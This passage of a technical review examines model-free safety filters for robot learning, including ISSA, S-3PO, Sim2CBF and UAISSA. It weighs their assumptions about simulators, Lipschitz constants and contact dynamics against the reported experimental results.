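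Suppose the agent proposes to coast, but only braking at 1.3 m/s² or more is safe. With a first step of 0.25, the search tries braking at 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75 m/s², and only the last is safe. Five halvings narrow the interval between 0.75 and 1.75 to less than 0.05 and give 1.31 m/s². The whole search takes eight one-step simulations.

If all the random directions miss the safe region, the filter tests a grid of actions over the whole range, making it finer until it finds a safe action. It then searches the line between that action and the proposed one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this procedure ends after a finite number of queries if the safe actions fill at least a small cube in the action space.

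That condition can fail when k is at its minimum, 0.5. A robot on the boundary that heads straight for an obstacle at top speed can then stay safe only by braking fully, so the safe actions form a set with zero volume, which a grid can miss. A designer can avoid this by choosing k slightly above the minimum.

### What the proof needs

The proof of forward invariance applies the same argument at every step. The design rule ensures that every state has a safe action, and the search finds one. The simulator predicts that this action leads to a state with φ ≤ 0, and because the simulator is correct, the robot reaches that state.

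The condition φ ≤ 0 does not guarantee a safe distance by itself, because a robot that is already too close to an obstacle but moving away fast also satisfies it. The theorem therefore covers only states where both φ ≤ 0 and d ≥ d_min. At d = d_min, φ ≤ 0 means ḋ is at least σ/k, so the distance is growing and the robot cannot cross the limit.

The 2021 proof assumes that the time between control steps is almost zero. The 2024 version allows a longer step dt, up to a bound, and sets n = 1. The margin σ must then exceed the most the gap can shrink in one step, which is 1 cm for a robot that moves at 1 m/s and acts every 0.01 seconds. Recovering from an unsafe start also requires a larger k. If φ must fall by 0.01 m per step when the robot faces the obstacle, the required k in the example doubles from 0.5 to 1.

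The required decrease shrinks to zero when the obstacle is directly to one side, so an unsafe robot could circle it forever at a constant distance. Zhao and colleagues add a routine that makes the robot speed up and then turn out of this orbit. In 20 trials from an unsafe start, the robot returned to within the limit in under 100 steps.

Zhao and colleagues call the method "model-free", and it does work without equations. The theorem still relies on a good deal of knowledge about the system:

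- The designer knows the limits on relative speed, acceleration and turning rate.
- In every state, some action produces any chosen combination of acceleration and turning rate within those limits.
- The task is collision avoidance in two dimensions.
- At most one obstacle is critical at any time.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state.
- A simulator returns the correct next state for any action the filter wants to test.

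The 2021 paper also assumes that f is bounded and Lipschitz continuous.

Zhao and colleagues consider the conditions on motion and obstacles easy to meet in practice, which seems fair for a wheeled robot in an open hall. The conditions are harder to meet for a legged robot, which cannot brake at will while its feet are off the ground, or for a robot between two pillars, which may have to approach one to get away from the other. People make them harder still to meet, because the limits apply to the robot's motion relative to the obstacle. If a pedestrian may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, v_max rises from 1 to 2.5 m/s and k must rise from 0.5 to 1.25. The robot must also be able to back away once it has stopped.

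The method relies on knowledge of the system in both the design rule's limits and the simulator, and either can be wrong on its own. Suppose the designer chose k = 0.5, but worn brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², and the simulator reproduces the wear correctly. The rule now requires k ≥ 0.625. On the boundary at top speed, φ rises at 0.2 m/s even under full braking, so every action is unsafe in the simulator. The grid search, as Zhao and colleagues write it, would keep refining the grid forever. The proof no longer applies, but a robot that braked fully would still stop in 0.31 m of the 0.5 m available because the index leaves spare room.

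### Results in Safety Gym

Zhao and colleagues tested ISSA in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A small robot that could drive and turn had to reach a goal or push a box to one, while either staying out of hazards, which are circles marked on the floor, or avoiding solid pillars. The agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, and ISSA filtered its actions throughout training.

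The comparison included constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on costs during training. Both had a cost limit of zero. The table gives results at the end of training, averaged over five random seeds, with plain PPO's return and cost set to 1 on each task. The sizes are the values of d_min.

| Task | ISSA return | ISSA cost | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CPO cost |
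|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.05 | 1.077 | 0 | 1.587 | 1.052 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.05 | 0.961 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.549 |
| Goal, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 1.008 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.553 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 0.895 | 0 | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, size 0.15 | 1.056 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.328 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, size 0.15 | 0.965 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.304 |
| Push, 1 hazard, size 0.15 | 0.841 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.231 |
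| Push, 4 hazards, size 0.15 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.328 |

ISSA had zero cost on all eight tasks, both throughout training and at the end. Its return averaged 95% ± 9% of the safe baselines' return. Those baselines, which included a safety layer based on a linear model, all violated the limit on every task. With a single small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did no better than plain PPO.

ISSA lost the most return relative to plain PPO on the push task with four hazards, where it earned 0.727 of PPO's return. Most of that loss probably comes from the task itself, since PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.72 and CPO 0.758 there while still entering hazards.

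### The simulator was also the test environment

Safety Gym runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. To test an action, ISSA advanced that same simulation by one step, computed φ, and restored the earlier state. The filter's model and the robot it protected were the same program with the same parameters, so the model was perfectly accurate by construction. Zhao and colleagues present digital twins as the natural source of such a model, but their experiments included no separate system for a twin to match.

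The zero-violation result is therefore good evidence that the index and the search work, since either could have failed, for instance if the robot had reached a state with no safe action. The guarantee also depends on a simulator accurate enough to protect a physical robot, and the result doesn't show that a user can build one.

A "digital twin" does not always model dynamics. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) builds a twin of a robot arm's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes and keeps it up to date with a wrist camera. The twin reproduces what the robot sees but not contact, friction or dynamics, which are left to the real robot, so it could not serve as f in ISSA.

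A general-purpose physics engine has its own inaccuracies. MuJoCo, for example, computes contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object. In *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a safety filter for robot arms, 59% of the collisions that MuJoCo recorded with the filter on involved no real overlap between the objects. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) states that its simulator-based method needs a well-calibrated, high-fidelity simulator. It argues that operators of robots in space, mines and nuclear facilities commonly have one, but its tests are numerical and vary only two uncertain parameters.

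### A wrong time step

In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the filter's model did differ from the system, but only in the length of a time step. A simulated robot moved past a fixed obstacle in steps of 0.01 seconds, while the filter tested each action over 0.00001 seconds.

This test used a different index, which is positive when the robot's line of travel passes through the obstacle. The index started positive, and the filter was supposed to bring it below zero and keep it there. Between steps 50 and 60, the index jumped to a large positive value. When the filter used the correct time step of 0.01 seconds, the index fell steadily until it was below zero.

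The filter had checked only the first thousandth of each step. Over such a short time, φ changes almost linearly, so the test shows little about how φ will curve over the rest of the step. The jump means only that the robot was on a line that crossed the obstacle, not that it hit the obstacle. Even so, the guarantee no longer held, because one number in an otherwise perfect model was wrong.

### The cost of queries

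Each query runs a physics engine, and simulation took 98% of ISSA's computing time. For the two-actuator robot, a search along 10 directions took 0.076 seconds on average without parallel computing. Using only 3 directions cut this to 0.023 seconds, but the safe actions the filter found were further from the agent's proposals. On the task with four large hazards, the return with 3 directions was 26% lower than with 10.

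Zhao and colleagues also tested Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 actuators, on a task with one hazard. ISSA again had no violations, and it had the highest return of all the methods. With 20 directions, the random search found a safe action 98% of the time, and ISSA used the grid for the rest. Each search took 0.46 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that must act ten times a second.

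More actuators can also make safe actions harder to find. If half the range of each actuator is safe, a robot with 12 actuators can safely use only 1/4,096 of its action space. The search directions are independent, so a computer can simulate them in parallel, and the code that He released as *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)* can spread the sampling over several processors. In an artificial problem where the safe fraction halved with each added dimension, the parallel search time stayed nearly constant as the number of directions grew.

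### Training with the filter and deploying without it

A robot without a fast onboard simulator cannot run ISSA after training. An agent that has always had a filter may also not have learned to avoid danger, as the ShieldNN tests suggested. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a method called S-3PO. In this method, ISSA filters every action during training, and the agent learns from what would have happened without the filter.

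For each proposed action, S-3PO queries the simulator for two next states, one after the agent's action and one after the filter's replacement. The difference in φ between them is the "imaginary cost". Training pushes the largest imaginary cost in each run towards zero while raising the reward. If that cost is exactly zero throughout a run, the filter never intervened, and the agent would have behaved identically without it. But training controls the cost only on average, and Sun and colleagues leave to future work how that average relates to safety without the filter. They also assume that the simulator matches the system exactly.

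Their results cover more robots than ISSA's Safety Gym tests. The table shows the average cost per episode at the end of training for some of these robots. TRPO is another standard learning algorithm with no safety constraint. Ant is a four-legged robot, and Walker has two legs.

| Task | TRPO, no filter | TRPO with ISSA | S-3PO with ISSA | S-3PO, filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 1 pillar | 0.241 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
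| Wheeled robot, 4 pillars | 0.411 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Wheeled robot, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.352 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.206 | 0.267 | 0.344 |

S-3PO worked well on the wheeled robot. On the task with eight pillars, the ISSA filter corrected the TRPO agent on 35% of steps but the S-3PO agent on only 2%, and removing the filter from the S-3PO agent did little harm. S-3PO's return on that task was about a fifth lower than TRPO's.

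Sun and colleagues describe S-3PO as free of training violations, but their own figures contradict this for Walker, where it did worse than an ordinary agent with no filter. The column for TRPO with ISSA is more troubling, because the filter failed even with a perfect simulator. The cost rises with the number of pillars, as one would expect if several obstacles are sometimes critical at once. The filter hardly helped TRPO on the two legged robots, probably because the design rule assumes that a robot can produce any acceleration on demand, and a walking robot cannot. The averages come from only two random seeds, so some of the differences may be chance, but they show that Doggo's clean record does not extend to every legged robot.

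### Simulator-based filters on real robots

Recent filters simulate many steps ahead, and some have run on hardware. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used MuJoCo to stop a robot arm from knocking over a cereal box. A person steered the arm by remote control and pushed the box while the filter corrected the commands.

This task has no simple formula like ISSA's index, so the filter computes an index by simulation. Starting from the current state, it simulates a backup policy that pulls the arm back towards its starting position. The index is the worst violation within 100 simulated steps. If the index is at most 0, then in simulation, pulling back now keeps the box from falling during those steps. The user no longer needs the design rule, but has to supply a backup policy that works and a long enough horizon.

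To choose an action, the filter simulates nine candidates, assumes that the index changes linearly between them, and solves a small quadratic program. As the index approaches 0, the filter blends the result with the backup action, until at 0 it applies only the backup action. It repeats each simulation with 50 random disturbances, for a total of 500 simulations of up to 100 steps per command. Run in parallel, these took 45 milliseconds on average and 66 at most. The speed problem that ISSA had with Doggo is therefore solvable, at least for this arm.

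There is less evidence for safety on hardware. Knoedler and colleagues show two representative trials, in which the filter was given the box's size and weight and tracked its position through printed markers. In a separate simulated test with another arm, the filter was given only a range for the box's weight, 1.3 to 1.7 kg, and simulated both extremes. It kept the box from toppling in 46 of 50 trials. Their proof assumes no disturbances and covers safety only at the simulated instants, so it does not rule out the four failures.

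*Policy Library CBF* (2026) reduces dependence on a single backup policy by simulating several in parallel and picking one whose predicted path stays safe. The method ran on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor that avoided virtual moving obstacles. Its guarantee still assumes certified backup policies.

All these filters test a limited number of actions or moments and assume the system behaves similarly in between. Knoedler and colleagues note that a strict bound on the error between their candidate actions would require a Lipschitz constant, which is difficult to obtain for a black-box simulator. They use the blend with the backup action to avoid needing one.

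## What does Lipschitz continuity add, and can the constant be known?

A Lipschitz constant lets a method prove how a system behaves between the states it has tested. The constant limits how quickly the test result can change from one state to another, so if a state passes by some margin, every state close enough to it must also pass. A method can therefore prove a property of infinitely many states by testing finitely many, as long as the tested states are close enough together and the constant is correct.

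### From grid points to the states between them

Berkenkamp and colleagues built their 2017 method on this argument. They define safety in terms of stability, meaning that the system must always be able to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright or a car driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. A region of attraction is a set of states from which a given policy brings the system to the goal without ever leaving the set. Such a set is forward invariant, so a user can enforce a separate safety limit at every step by keeping the region inside the safe set.

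To find a region of attraction, control engineers use a Lyapunov function v, which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is a common choice. Suppose that in every state with v ≤ c, apart from the goal itself, one step under the policy π lowers v:

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x).

Here f again gives the next state. The states with v ≤ c then form a region of attraction, because the system could leave only if v rose above c. The condition on v is stricter than the condition on a safety index, which may rise as long as it stays at or below 0.

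No computer can check the inequality at every state, so Berkenkamp and colleagues divide the state space into cells and check one grid point in each. Every state lies within a distance τ of its grid point, where distance means the sum of the differences in all coordinates. The argument then needs a Lipschitz constant for each function involved: L_v for the Lyapunov function, L_f for the dynamics and L_π for the policy. Suppose that L_v = 1, L_f = 2, L_π = 1 and τ = 0.02, and compare a state x with its grid point:

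1. The two actions differ by at most L_π × 0.02 = 0.02, so state and action together differ by at most 0.04.
2. The two next states differ by at most L_f × 0.04 = 0.08.
3. The values of v at the next states differ by at most L_v × 0.08 = 0.08, and those at the present states by at most L_v × 0.02 = 0.02.

The change in v over one step therefore differs by at most 0.1 between x and its grid point. In general, the difference is at most L_Δv·τ, with

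L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v,

which is 5 in the example. If v falls by more than 0.1 at every grid point in the region, it falls everywhere in the region. The theorem applies this test to the pessimistic end of a learned model's error bars, so with a calibrated model the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now suppose L_f is really 4. Then L_Δv is 9, and v must fall by 0.18 at each grid point. A grid point where v falls by 0.12 passes the old test, but the correct bound allows v to rise by as much as 0.06 at a nearby state. The certificate is therefore invalid, although the system may still be safe.

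States close to the goal cannot pass the test, because v cannot fall by 0.1 where it is already below 0.1. The method therefore needs an initial policy known to stabilize the system in a small set around the goal, and it accepts the states in that set without testing them. The designer can often derive this policy from a rough model, because most models are accurate near the goal. So Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown error, and learn the error with a Gaussian process.

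In each round of learning, the algorithm searches for a policy and the largest c for which all grid points pass. It then considers the state-action pairs in the region defined by c whose next state stays inside that region even under the pessimistic forecast, and picks the one where the model's error bars are widest. It drives the system to that state, takes the action, records the result and refits the model. As the error bars shrink, more grid points pass and the region can grow.

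The number of grid cells grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and every state must be within 0.02 of a cell's centre, where distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. With two variables, the cells can have sides of 0.02, and the grid needs 2,500 of them. With six variables, the sides must shrink to 1/150, and the grid needs about 10¹³ cells. A larger Lipschitz constant requires a finer grid. If L_f is 4 and the required decrease stays at 0.1, the cells must be 1.8 times finer along every axis, so a six-dimensional grid needs 34 times as many. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adapting the size of the cells to the region. They add that the check need not run in real time, because the system can keep using the last verified policy.

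### Which constants did the experiment use?

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to keep it from falling once it tilts past a certain angle. The known part of the model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and v was an estimate of the policy's long-term cost. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

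The practical version of the method departs from the theorem in several ways.

| Quantity | What the theorem needs | What the experiment used |
|---|---|---|
| L_v | A bound over the whole state space | Local values |
| L_π | A bound for the policy | A conservative estimate for the neural network |
| L_f | A bound for the true dynamics | No reported value |
| Width of the error bars | Wide enough for all states and actions at once | Fixed at 2 standard deviations |

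Using local values of L_v leaves the guarantee intact, since the argument only compares neighbouring states. The narrower error bars weaken it, because they hold with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose them because the theoretical ones would have slowed learning.

The missing L_f matters most to anyone who wants to reuse the method. An engineer could calculate L_f from the equations of a simulated pendulum, but would need another way to obtain it for a real machine with unknown friction and wear. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can enlarge a safe region without a failure in a problem with two state variables, but it does not show how a user would obtain L_f.

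### Why sampling underestimates the constant

One way to estimate the Lipschitz constant is to measure the system's response at many inputs and take the steepest slope between any two measurements. Without noise, this estimate can equal the true constant but never exceed it, because the constant must also cover pairs of inputs that nobody measured. Any error is therefore an underestimate, which is the unsafe direction.

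Suppose a response has slope 2 everywhere except in a band 0.01 wide, where the slope is 4. An engineer who measures the response at intervals of 0.02 will find a slope of at most 3, even if the whole band falls between two measurements. In the grid example, L_f = 3 gives a required decrease of 0.14, but the correct value, L_f = 4, gives 0.18.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless they cover every possible input. Otherwise, they can give only a lower bound with a stated confidence. Although the title refers to an upper bound, the paper's result is that this lower bound approaches the true constant as data accumulate.

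Noise can make the estimated constant too large, because two measurements at the same input that differ only through noise imply an infinite slope. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020), which uses the constant to detect that a model no longer fits its system, corrects for noise of known maximum size. It also gives a sample size, N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 samples are enough. But the formula only limits how often further samples from the same source would contradict the estimate, here to less than 1% of the time. A small region where the slope exceeds the estimate could account for less than 1% of the samples and still invalidate a safety proof.

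Estimating the constant from data is also circular. Berkenkamp and colleagues use it to decide whether the agent may enter unvisited states, but data from visited states cannot show how abruptly the system responds elsewhere. For example, data from a car that has only cornered gently does not show how suddenly its tyres lose grip.

### Estimating beyond the steepest sample

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, try to correct the underestimate by using all the sampled slopes instead of only the steepest. They treat the slopes as draws from a probability distribution whose upper end is the true constant. They approximate that distribution with kernel density estimation, which replaces each sampled slope with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. Their estimate of the constant is the largest slope at which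 the summed curve is still above a small threshold. This is usually higher than the steepest sample because the bumps spread beyond the data.

The method assumes that the unknown function is twice continuously differentiable and that its steepest part lies within the region the data cover. The second assumption rules out the circularity. The function 1.5 sin(q) is steepest at 0, so it satisfies this assumption if the data lie on both sides of 0, but the user has to know that the data cover the steepest part.

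Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the steepest sampled slope is close to the true constant with high probability. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the worst case their theorem covers, halving the error takes about twice as many samples with one input, 8 times as many with two, and 2,048 times as many with six. They do not prove that the kernel estimate lies above the true constant, which a safety argument requires.

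The evidence for that comes from tests on five functions of one variable, with at least 100 samples and 100 repetitions for each setting. Every estimate was too high. For a function with a true constant of 8.378, the average estimate was 8.97 from 100 samples and 8.51 from 500. The method also worked on two functions that were not differentiable everywhere, even though they violated its assumption. But these tests provide little evidence about how it would perform on a robot with a dozen inputs.

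Chakrabarty and colleagues use the constant without the grid. They split the dynamics into a known linear part and an unknown remainder, then solve an optimization problem for a linear policy that stabilizes the system for every remainder whose constant is at most the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy becomes more conservative or the problem has no solution, and if it is too low, the policy is no longer guaranteed to stabilize the system.

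In simulation, the estimated Lipschitz constant for a pendulum was 11.511 from 50 data points, compared with a true value of 11.038. For a linear system with 20 state variables, the estimate was 0.43 from 500 data points, compared with a true value of 0.34, and the resulting policies stabilized the system from 100 random starting states. In one pendulum test, however, a policy that ignored the nonlinearity and one with random initial weights also stabilized the system, though with a higher control cost. That test shows that using the estimate improved performance, but gives no evidence that the estimate was necessary for safety. In another pendulum test, where the agent learned while controlling the system, starting with random initial weights made the states diverge at first, while starting with the policy based on the estimate did not.

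### Trusting a model only near its data

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) trains a neural network g to imitate the true dynamics f, then estimates the Lipschitz constant L of the error f − g. If the network is good, the error is small and changes slowly, so L can be far below the constant of f itself. The paper certifies the model only in a trusted region made up of balls around the training data, so L has to hold only there.

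Within this region, the network's error is at most

ε = L·b + e,

where b is the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. In a one-dimensional illustration in the paper, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186. More data reduce b, and a better network reduces e and usually L.

To estimate L, Knuth and colleagues draw a batch of random pairs, record the steepest slope, and repeat this for many batches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, limits the shapes that the distribution of these steepest slopes can take as the batches grow. One possible shape, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper limit, which is the Lipschitz constant. They fit this distribution to the recorded slopes, test the fit, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the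 true constant with probability ρ.

That probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. A successful test of fit shows only that the data don't clearly contradict the distribution, not that the distribution is right. Knuth and colleagues need two more constants for the network itself, so the overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³, or about 93% for the ρ = 0.975 used in their experiments. The chance of failure doesn't grow over a long run, as it would if it applied to each step separately, because the bound holds at every step if the three constants are high enough.

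The planner looks for a path on which every state and action stays at least ε inside the trusted region and every state stays at least ε from obstacles. It also checks that the controller can correct the previous step's error at each step. These corrections keep the real system within ε of the plan, but they require at least as many independent controls as state variables. A robot arm with a velocity command for each joint meets this requirement, but the braking vehicle has only one control for two state variables, distance and speed.

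The table shows the largest tracking errors in simulation. The ordinary planner used learned dynamics but did not check the trusted region or whether correction was possible. The arm simulation used MuJoCo.

| System | Data for training / for the constants | Bound ε | Worst error, trusted region | Worst error, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
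| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 9 million / 1 million | 0.134 | About 0.01 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 / 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The error never exceeded the bound. In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor followed 500 different plans and the arm followed 20, all without a collision. The arm's worst error in those tests was 0.107, just below the bound of 0.111. The arm's collision checker tested random positions near the plan and could have missed an obstacle, so its collision-free result depends partly on a step that the proof doesn't cover. The quadrotor model let the controller set all six velocities directly, which is impossible on a real quadrotor.

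The comparison is strong evidence that a learned model can be accurate near its data but useless elsewhere. However, Knuth and colleagues assume that independent random samples from the region of interest are available before planning begins. These are easy to get in a simulator, but on a real machine someone has to collect them safely without the guarantee.

### Methods that still take the constant as given

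Recent papers have not settled whether the constant can be known. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) extends sampled transitions to nearby states using a constant that it assumes is known, though not necessarily tight. It justifies this assumption by noting that many methods can estimate the constant from data. But the guarantee is deterministic only if the user has a valid constant, and relying on an estimate makes the guarantee uncertain again. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that its method is therefore not completely model-free. That description is fair, although finding one valid constant takes much less work than finding the equations of the dynamics.

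Another approach is to derive as many constants as possible analytically. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) derives three of its four constants this way and uses data only to find the constant for the unknown dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) obtains Lipschitz continuity from the smoothness it already assumes in its Gaussian process. The user then has one fewer assumption to state but must choose the smoothness correctly.

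*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) recomputes local constants at every step by changing the state slightly in its model and measuring the effect. These can be less conservative than a global constant, which must cover the steepest point in the state space. However, this method measures the slope only at the current state, and the filter needs a bound that holds all the way to the nearest certified state. If the response becomes steeper on the way, the local constant is too low. The paper leaves global estimation, and the stronger guarantee it would allow, to future work.

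### Impacts and contact

All these methods assume that a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but none exists for impact with perfectly rigid ground. Suppose a robot's foot moves down at 1 m/s towards such ground, and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds. If the foot starts 10.1 mm above the ground, it is still in the air after one step and still moves at about 1 m/s. If it starts at 9.9 mm, it has landed and its speed is 0. A 0.2 mm difference in height therefore leads to a 1 m/s difference in speed, a slope of 5,000. Starting heights 0.02 mm apart, on either side of 10 mm, give a slope of 50,000, and the slope grows without limit as the heights get closer.

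Real surfaces deform slightly, so a Lipschitz constant may exist, but it is too large to use. With L_f = 5,000 in the earlier grid example, a required decrease of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁰ cells in two dimensions and almost 10³³ in six.

Simulators can hide the problem because their surfaces are often softer than real ones. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, rolled a simulated 10 cm cube in MuJoCo at three levels of stiffness. Even at the stiffest level, which is close to the simulator's default, the cube sank to a maximum depth of 12 mm into the ground on average. Real objects of this kind usually deform too little to see. A Lipschitz constant measured in such a simulator would therefore be far too low for the real cube.

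Stiffness also makes the dynamics harder to learn. Parmar and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the cube's motion one time step ahead, then fed the predictions back in to forecast the next third of a second. These forecasts were worse from networks trained on 5,000 rolls of the hardest cube than from networks trained on 50 rolls of the softest. The researchers attribute part of this to neural networks' tendency to learn smooth functions. In a simple example from *ContactNets* (2020), an ordinary network fitted to an object's speed before and after impact replaced the sudden change with a smooth curve. A model with the rules of contact built in recovered the height of the ground almost exactly.

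In the method of Knuth and colleagues, f − g therefore keeps the jump that g has smoothed away. If the samples include impacts, the estimated constant will probably exceed 1, and the algorithm will then correctly report failure. If the samples don't include impacts, the user gets no warning. The robot arm's task was to move around a table without touching it, but a robot that walks or grasps cannot avoid contact.

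One response is to smooth the contact model. In a rigid model, two objects exert no force on each other until the gap between them is zero. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, 2026) uses a model in which force × gap = κ, so the force rises gradually as the objects approach. The safety limit is a maximum contact force. At a force of 0.25 N, reducing κ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ increases the slope of force against gap from 625 to 62,500 N per metre in magnitude. The safety filter approximates the force as a linear function of the action and solves a quadratic program.

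Less smoothing makes the model more realistic and made the linear approximation more accurate in the reported tests, but it did not always make the filter safer. In one simulation with a box, only one of the four values of the smoothing parameter κ, 10⁻⁴, kept the force within the 0.25 N limit. Larger and smaller values failed because κ also changes the force itself and the box's path. On a simulated hopping robot, more smoothing always gave a larger margin.

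Lee and colleagues then added a fixed safety margin, which they chose from the largest or nearly the largest errors in simulated trials. Without the margin, the filter slightly exceeded the force limit in all four simulated systems. With the margin, it exceeded the limit in none. Their proof requires the margin to cover the true approximation error, but a margin taken from trials may be too small, just as a sampled slope may be, because the trials may not have included the worst case.

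The proof also applies only to the smoothed model. To extend it to rigid contact, the user must add a second margin to cover the difference between the smoothed and rigid models. Lee and colleagues derive this margin but do not test it. It equals the object's effective mass times the range of possible speeds after contact, divided by the time step. For a 10-gram box, a range of 1 m/s and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the margin would be 1 N, which is four times the force limit in the box example. No action would then pass the filter.

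*Learning to Nudge* (2026) trains a barrier function for a robot that has to push through cluttered objects. It uses the recent history of the robot's interaction with each object instead of an explicit contact model, so safety depends on whether the learned function captures the effects of contact correctly.

Engineers can also keep the jump by modeling the dynamics as a hybrid system, which follows smooth equations between impacts and a second rule that resets the state at each impact. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) sets one barrier condition for the smooth motion and another for the jumps, and uses a pendulum that hits an obstacle as its example. A Lipschitz constant then has to hold only between impacts, where it can be moderate. However, the designer must know which states trigger an impact and what each impact does to the state. Both are easy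 to write down for a pendulum and a fixed wall, but a controller for a legged robot on rubble would need the height and hardness of the ground under each foot before it lands.

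## What does a method assume when it learns the dynamics and bounds the error?

Engineers can often record a system's transitions even when they have neither its equations nor a faithful simulator. A filter can use a model fitted to those records in place of f, as long as it leaves a large enough margin for the model's error. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) replaces ISSA's simulator with a Gaussian process to build such a filter, called the uncertainty-aware implicit safe set algorithm (UAISSA). Its guarantee depends on a dataset that covers the whole state space and on a number β that sets the width of the model's error bars.

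### A pessimistic forecast of the safety index

For each action that the filter considers, the Gaussian process returns a predicted next state μ and a standard deviation σ, added up over the state variables. (ISSA's index also has a margin called σ, but UAISSA sets that margin to zero.) The filter then computes

U = φ(μ) + L_φ·β·σ.

If the model is calibrated, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction. L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the safety index, so φ at the true next state can exceed φ(μ) by at most L_φ·β·σ. The filter uses ISSA's search procedure to find the action closest to the agent's proposal for which

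U < max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

Suppose the current φ is 0, the model predicts φ = −0.5 for some action, L_φ = 2 and β = 3. The filter accepts the action if σ is 0.05, because U is −0.2, but rejects it if σ is 0.1, because U is then +0.1 even though the prediction is the same.

This caution creates a new feasibility problem. Even when a state has a safe action, the filter may reject it because the model has too little data nearby. UAISSA solves this by choosing the data before training starts.

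### A transition from every part of the state space

The index has the same form as ISSA's with n = 1, so φ = d_min − d − kḋ. UAISSA assumes that from every state, some action increases ḋ, the rate at which the distance to the obstacle changes. For the braking vehicle, braking does this until the vehicle stands still, after which it would have to reverse. Let Δ be the increase that some action can achieve in one step from even the least favourable state. The designer then prepares the filter as follows:

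1. Divide the state space into a grid, so that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid state.
2. From each grid state, try actions until one raises ḋ by more than Δ/2, and record that transition.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these transitions and check whether the grid is fine enough for the proof. If not, shrink τ and start again.
4. Choose k large enough that the recorded action lowers φ sufficiently at every grid state.

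The last step works because a larger k gives more weight to the increase in ḋ. Suppose that in one step the robot moves 0.01 m closer to the obstacle while ḋ rises by 0.04 m/s, and that φ must fall by η = 0.05. If the designer subtracts 0.01 m/s from the rise to cover the gaps in the grid and the model's error, k must exceed (0.05 + 0.01)/(0.04 − 0.01) = 2.

The data contain no noise, so the model is exact at each recorded transition and σ is 0 there. For a state between grid points, the proof uses the action recorded at the nearest grid state and extends the result with Lipschitz constants, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. The proof also needs a bound on how much σ grows away from the grid state, which follows from the smoothness of the Gaussian process.

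Zhao and colleagues motivate the method by noting that transitions are easier to obtain than a model of the dynamics. That is true for ordinary driving, but this dataset must also include dangerous states. For the braking vehicle, someone would have to place it a metre from the wall at 20 m/s and record how it responds to braking. They might have to try several braking rates before one met the requirement in step 2. A simulator can produce these transitions, but a user with a simulator already has the black-box model that UAISSA was meant to replace. On a real machine, collecting the data could cause the accidents that the filter is supposed to prevent.

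According to the paper's appendix, a grid is necessary because the proof fails for any state too far from the data. More selective sampling would therefore need a different proof, such as one that covers only the states the system can reach from a safe start.

### The two-joint arm

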